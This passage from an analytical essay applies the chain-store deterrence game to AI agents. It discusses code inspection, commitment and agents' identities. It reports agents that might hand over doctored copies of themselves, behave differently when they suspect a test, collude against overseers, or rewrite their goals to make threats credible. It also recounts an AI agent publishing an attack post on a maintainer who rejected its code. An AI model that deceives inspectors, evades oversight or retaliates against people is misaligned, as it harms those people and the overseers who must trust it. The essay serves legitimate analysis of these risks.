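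These results also depend on a last period. In an endless series, deterrence can survive any signal, since challengers may stay out even when they know the incumbent is normal. Many AI agents will have no known last dispute, so transparency alone may not stop them from fighting for reputation.

### Showing instead of fighting

In the chain store game with signals, the incumbent can't control what challengers learn, but AI agents might choose to reveal information about themselves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on conflict between advanced AIs, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that capable agents may avoid many costly conflicts by proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. Suppose two agents would fight because they disagree about which is stronger. If each could prove its strength and commit to accepting the result of a lottery, they could hold one instead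 of fighting, with the same chances of winning but without the damage.

When an agent refuses to be inspected, others may still be able to infer how tough it is. If proof of toughness is easy to provide, the toughest agents will offer it to deter challengers. Challengers will then expect the silent agents to be less tough on average, which gives the toughest of those a reason to offer proof too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. It takes only one step in the chain store game, which has two types of incumbent. The tough incumbent proves that it is tough, so everyone can infer that a silent one is normal.

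Full disclosure can be dangerous if it reveals a weakness the other side could exploit. Clifton and his coauthors suggest that agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have the copies report back only what the agents need to know to reach a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, formally models agents that disclose information only if the other side commits to an agreement. If agents can do this, there is always an equilibrium in which they settle without waste, although they still have to choose it.

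In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study small programs that play the prisoner's dilemma using information about each other. One program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues then gave programs only partial information, of the kind an agent might get by questioning a rival or learning which company made it. The more information the programs could get about each other, the more they cooperated. This is encouraging for peace between agents, but Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents could use the same ability to collude against the people overseeing them.

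### Is it the real code?

All this works only if the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Theorists usually assume that it is. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), for example, gives each agent "a valid copy" of the other's source code. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one respondent calls the problem "pretty hard" and unsolved.

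An agent that wants to seem tough has a reason to hand over a doctored copy of itself that never gives way. Even a true copy may not prove how the agent will act, since the operator could later replace it, or the agent might behave differently when it suspects a test. A trusted company could run both agents on its own machines and vouch for them, but each side would then have to trust the company. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic methods of commitment bring security risks, and that language models sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived in games where they could read each other's programs.

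Reading an agent's real code may not help much either, because the numbers that make up a language model don't directly show how much it will endure before it gives way. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure, which makes dangerous misjudgments between AIs and people especially likely. Clifton and his coauthors concede that for very complex agents, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run expensive simulations of them. They also point out that AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other, and that an agent that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals.

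More capable agents may solve these problems in ways nobody has thought of, but they may also find better ways to fake the evidence. For now, a counterpart that wants to know whether an AI agent will give way mostly has to judge by its conduct, as the chain store's challengers do.

### Toughness that passes inspection

If inspection worked perfectly, a normal incumbent could no longer pass for a tough one, so fighting to look tough would be pointless in a series with a known end. But inspection would also expose any agent that really will retaliate no matter how much it loses, and challengers would believe its threats without seeing a fight.

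This gives an agent a reason to become tough. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI whose goals others can partly observe might change those goals to make its threats believable or to resist blackmail. The calm herder who lost his sheep could not decide to have a temper, but an AI agent might be able to rewrite itself to value retaliation and then show thieves the new code. The code would be hard to fake, unlike a scowl, but the agent would still be worse off for the change if too many thieves came anyway.

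A dispassionate agent that adopted an honor motive for calculated reasons would then fight even when fighting no longer brought any benefit, unless it had kept a way to change back. Training could also leave an agent with a readiness to retaliate that nobody chose, and inspection would make that readiness just as visible as a deliberately adopted motive.

Commitment causes further trouble when both sides use it. If two agents each commit to accepting no less than 60 percent of a disputed sum, both will carry out their threats and both will lose. Clifton and his coauthors stress that better proof does not solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They also warn that making threats more believable could encourage agents to make more of them, some of which would end in fights.

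One partial remedy is a fallback, in which an agent commits to a demand but also to a second round of bargaining if the other side's demand is incompatible with its own. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves and describes the practical problems with them. An agent would be safer if it bound itself to accept reasonable settlements and not to punish refusals, but the same techniques would also let it bind itself to reject such settlements and punish refusals.

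### One reputation for many copies

People who have dealt with one copy of an AI agent may expect the other copies to behave the same way. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports an experiment with 720 participants in which a chatbot or a human assistant behaved immorally. Participants thought worse of the culprit and of its whole group, either chatbots or human assistants. The experiment concerned morality rather than toughness, but people who see one copy act stubbornly have better reason to expect the same of other copies than the participants had for judging all chatbots by one, because the copies are the same model.

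When copies of an agent share a reputation, a fight by one copy can influence challengers to all the others. In the Princeton experiment, a fight loses the incumbent 90 points, and each challenger that stays away is worth 140. Suppose a company runs 1,000 other copies of an agent, each of which will face one more challenger. If news of a fight makes each challenger a tenth of a percentage point less likely to enter, the company gains 140 points on average, more than the 90 it loses by fighting. A copy that works for the company's total should therefore fight, even if it will never have another dispute itself.

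The result changes if every copy works for a different user. The copy that fights then loses its own user 90 points, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people. An agent loyal to its user would give way and leave the fighting to other copies. If they all reason like this, none will fight. A shared reputation therefore gives copies a reason to fight only if they have a common owner or a common goal.

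Copying also weakens bluffs. A challenger that can rent or download the same model can privately simulate the dispute a thousand times and note when the model gives way, without risking a real fight. But this tests only the model, so it may reveal little about an agent with secret instructions. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) reports that a 2025 index of AI agents found most of them ran on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and that agents sharing a model differ in how their makers set them up.

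### Agents that can start again under a new name

*Dissociative Identity* argues that language-model agents lack the stable identity that reputation requires. Hu and colleagues discuss reputation for trustworthiness, but much of their argument would also apply to reputation for resolve. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and stored memories, and its operator can swap any of these without changing the agent's name. After such a change, the agent's past fights are a poor guide to what it will do next. An agent with a bad record can start afresh under a new name in seconds. Somebody could also clone a respected agent, alter the clone and profit from the resemblance.

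They add that punishment can't teach such an agent anything lasting, because a model's weights don't change while it is in use and its operator can erase the record of the punishment. One of the eight conditions they list as necessary for a reputation system is that losing a good name must hurt. In support, they cite research in which social exclusion activated the same brain region as physical pain.

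This condition is stricter than resolve requires. The chain store is ready to fight even though it feels no pain. An agent needs to know its record, expect more disputes under the same name, and care about how they turn out. It can do all of this with fixed weights if it reads the record before it acts.

Easy renaming is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an incumbent that gives way can change its name unnoticed. If a new name were enough to keep challengers away, a challenged incumbent would do better to give way and rename itself than to fight. Challengers would foresee this and enter. So a new name can't deter anyone unless tough agents are already common. Challengers should be especially doubtful about new names, since some agents have them only because they gave way under their old ones.

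This doesn't end fighting for reputation, because an old name with a record of fights can still be valuable. It may even force each newcomer to fight before anyone takes it seriously. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result for trust, in which honest newcomers must accept poor treatment for a while because dishonest ones can keep coming back.

Reputation may still matter for agents with a lasting account or owner. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies, and reply that a company's reputation depends on people who suffer when it suffers, such as shareholders and employees. But the same is true of an agent with a lasting owner. If a firm loses money whenever its agents look weak, it has a reason to keep them tough every time it changes the model. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works today, while an operator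 can usually be identified, but they expect more agents to have remote or absent owners.

As a remedy, they suggest binding an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change resets its reputation. They also acknowledge that large deposits could make it unprofitable to create new identities. Both measures would help people decide which agents to trust, but they could also give agents a reason to fight by making their reputations worth defending.

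An AI agent's account can outlast the models behind it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Matplotlib charting library, rejected code from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator later came forward anonymously and explained that he had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies. Whichever model wrote the post, others could connect it with the agent's name, and the next person to review its code would have known what might follow a rejection.

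### Working for someone with pride

MJ Rathbun's operator had also given the agent a personality. In an interview in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh describes a file that called the agent a "programming god" and told it to be opinionated and stand up for itself. According to The Decoder, the operator says he neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it, and he has apologized. If that is true, he gave the agent something like pride but did not ask it to fight. The incident is not clear evidence of fighting for reputation, because the agent lost little by publishing the post and may not have meant it as a warning to others.

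An agent without pride can also take orders from someone who has it. A person, company or state might tell its agent never to let an insult pass, or to protect its standing in every negotiation. An agent that tries to do what its principal wants will fight whenever the principal would, so in this case *h* measures the principal's pride.

Human subordinates sometimes soften such orders, as the sugar trust's nervous director tried to do. An obedient AI agent might follow its instructions to the end, even after its principal had calmed down. It could also do better than a human subordinate by working out what a fight would cost and asking for confirmation before starting one. Which it does depends on how its developer built it.

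Agents may also misjudge what their principals want. Clifton and his coauthors note that an AI that learns people's preferences from their behavior might copy aggressive choices that those people would not defend on reflection. Someone who once sent an angry reply to a supplier may not want every later dispute handled that way.

Even a calm principal may order its agent not to concede, because an agent that can't concede is a useful negotiator. The other side will then try to appeal to the principal, who can usually change the orders. To keep the threat credible, the principal has to make the orders hard to reverse, which also makes it harder to stop a fight that began by mistake.

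Delegation also preserves the doubt that the chain store's bluff depends on. Even if everyone knew that a model had no pride, challengers could rarely be sure that nobody had told it to fight every challenge. In a long series of challenges, a small chance of such orders is enough to deter them. To remove this doubt, an agent would have to prove both which model it was running on and what its instructions were.

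### Which conditions are likely to hold

The table shows how each condition affects the incentive to fight for reputation and how likely that condition is to hold for AI agents. The judgments in the last column are tentative and could change quickly if inspection improves.

| Condition | Effect on fighting for reputation | Is it likely to hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Many counterparts | Encourages it, because one fight can influence many later disputes | Yes for widely used agents, especially when one owner runs many copies; no for an agent that does a single job and shuts down |
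| Conduct that others can see | Encourages it, because an unseen fight deters only the opponent | Yes on platforms that keep public records; often not in private negotiations |
| Doubt about the agent's type | Encourages it when the series has a known end, though partial evidence can cause fights that complete doubt would have prevented | Yes for now, because models are hard to read and their instructions are often secret |
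| Lasting identity | Encourages it, because the agent keeps the benefit of earlier fights | Yes for agents with a lasting account or owner; no for agents that can change names freely |
| Means of commitment | Discourages it if agents commit to settlements, but can cause fights if they commit to threats | Partly: owners can sign contracts or put down deposits, but agents can't yet reliably prove what their code will do |
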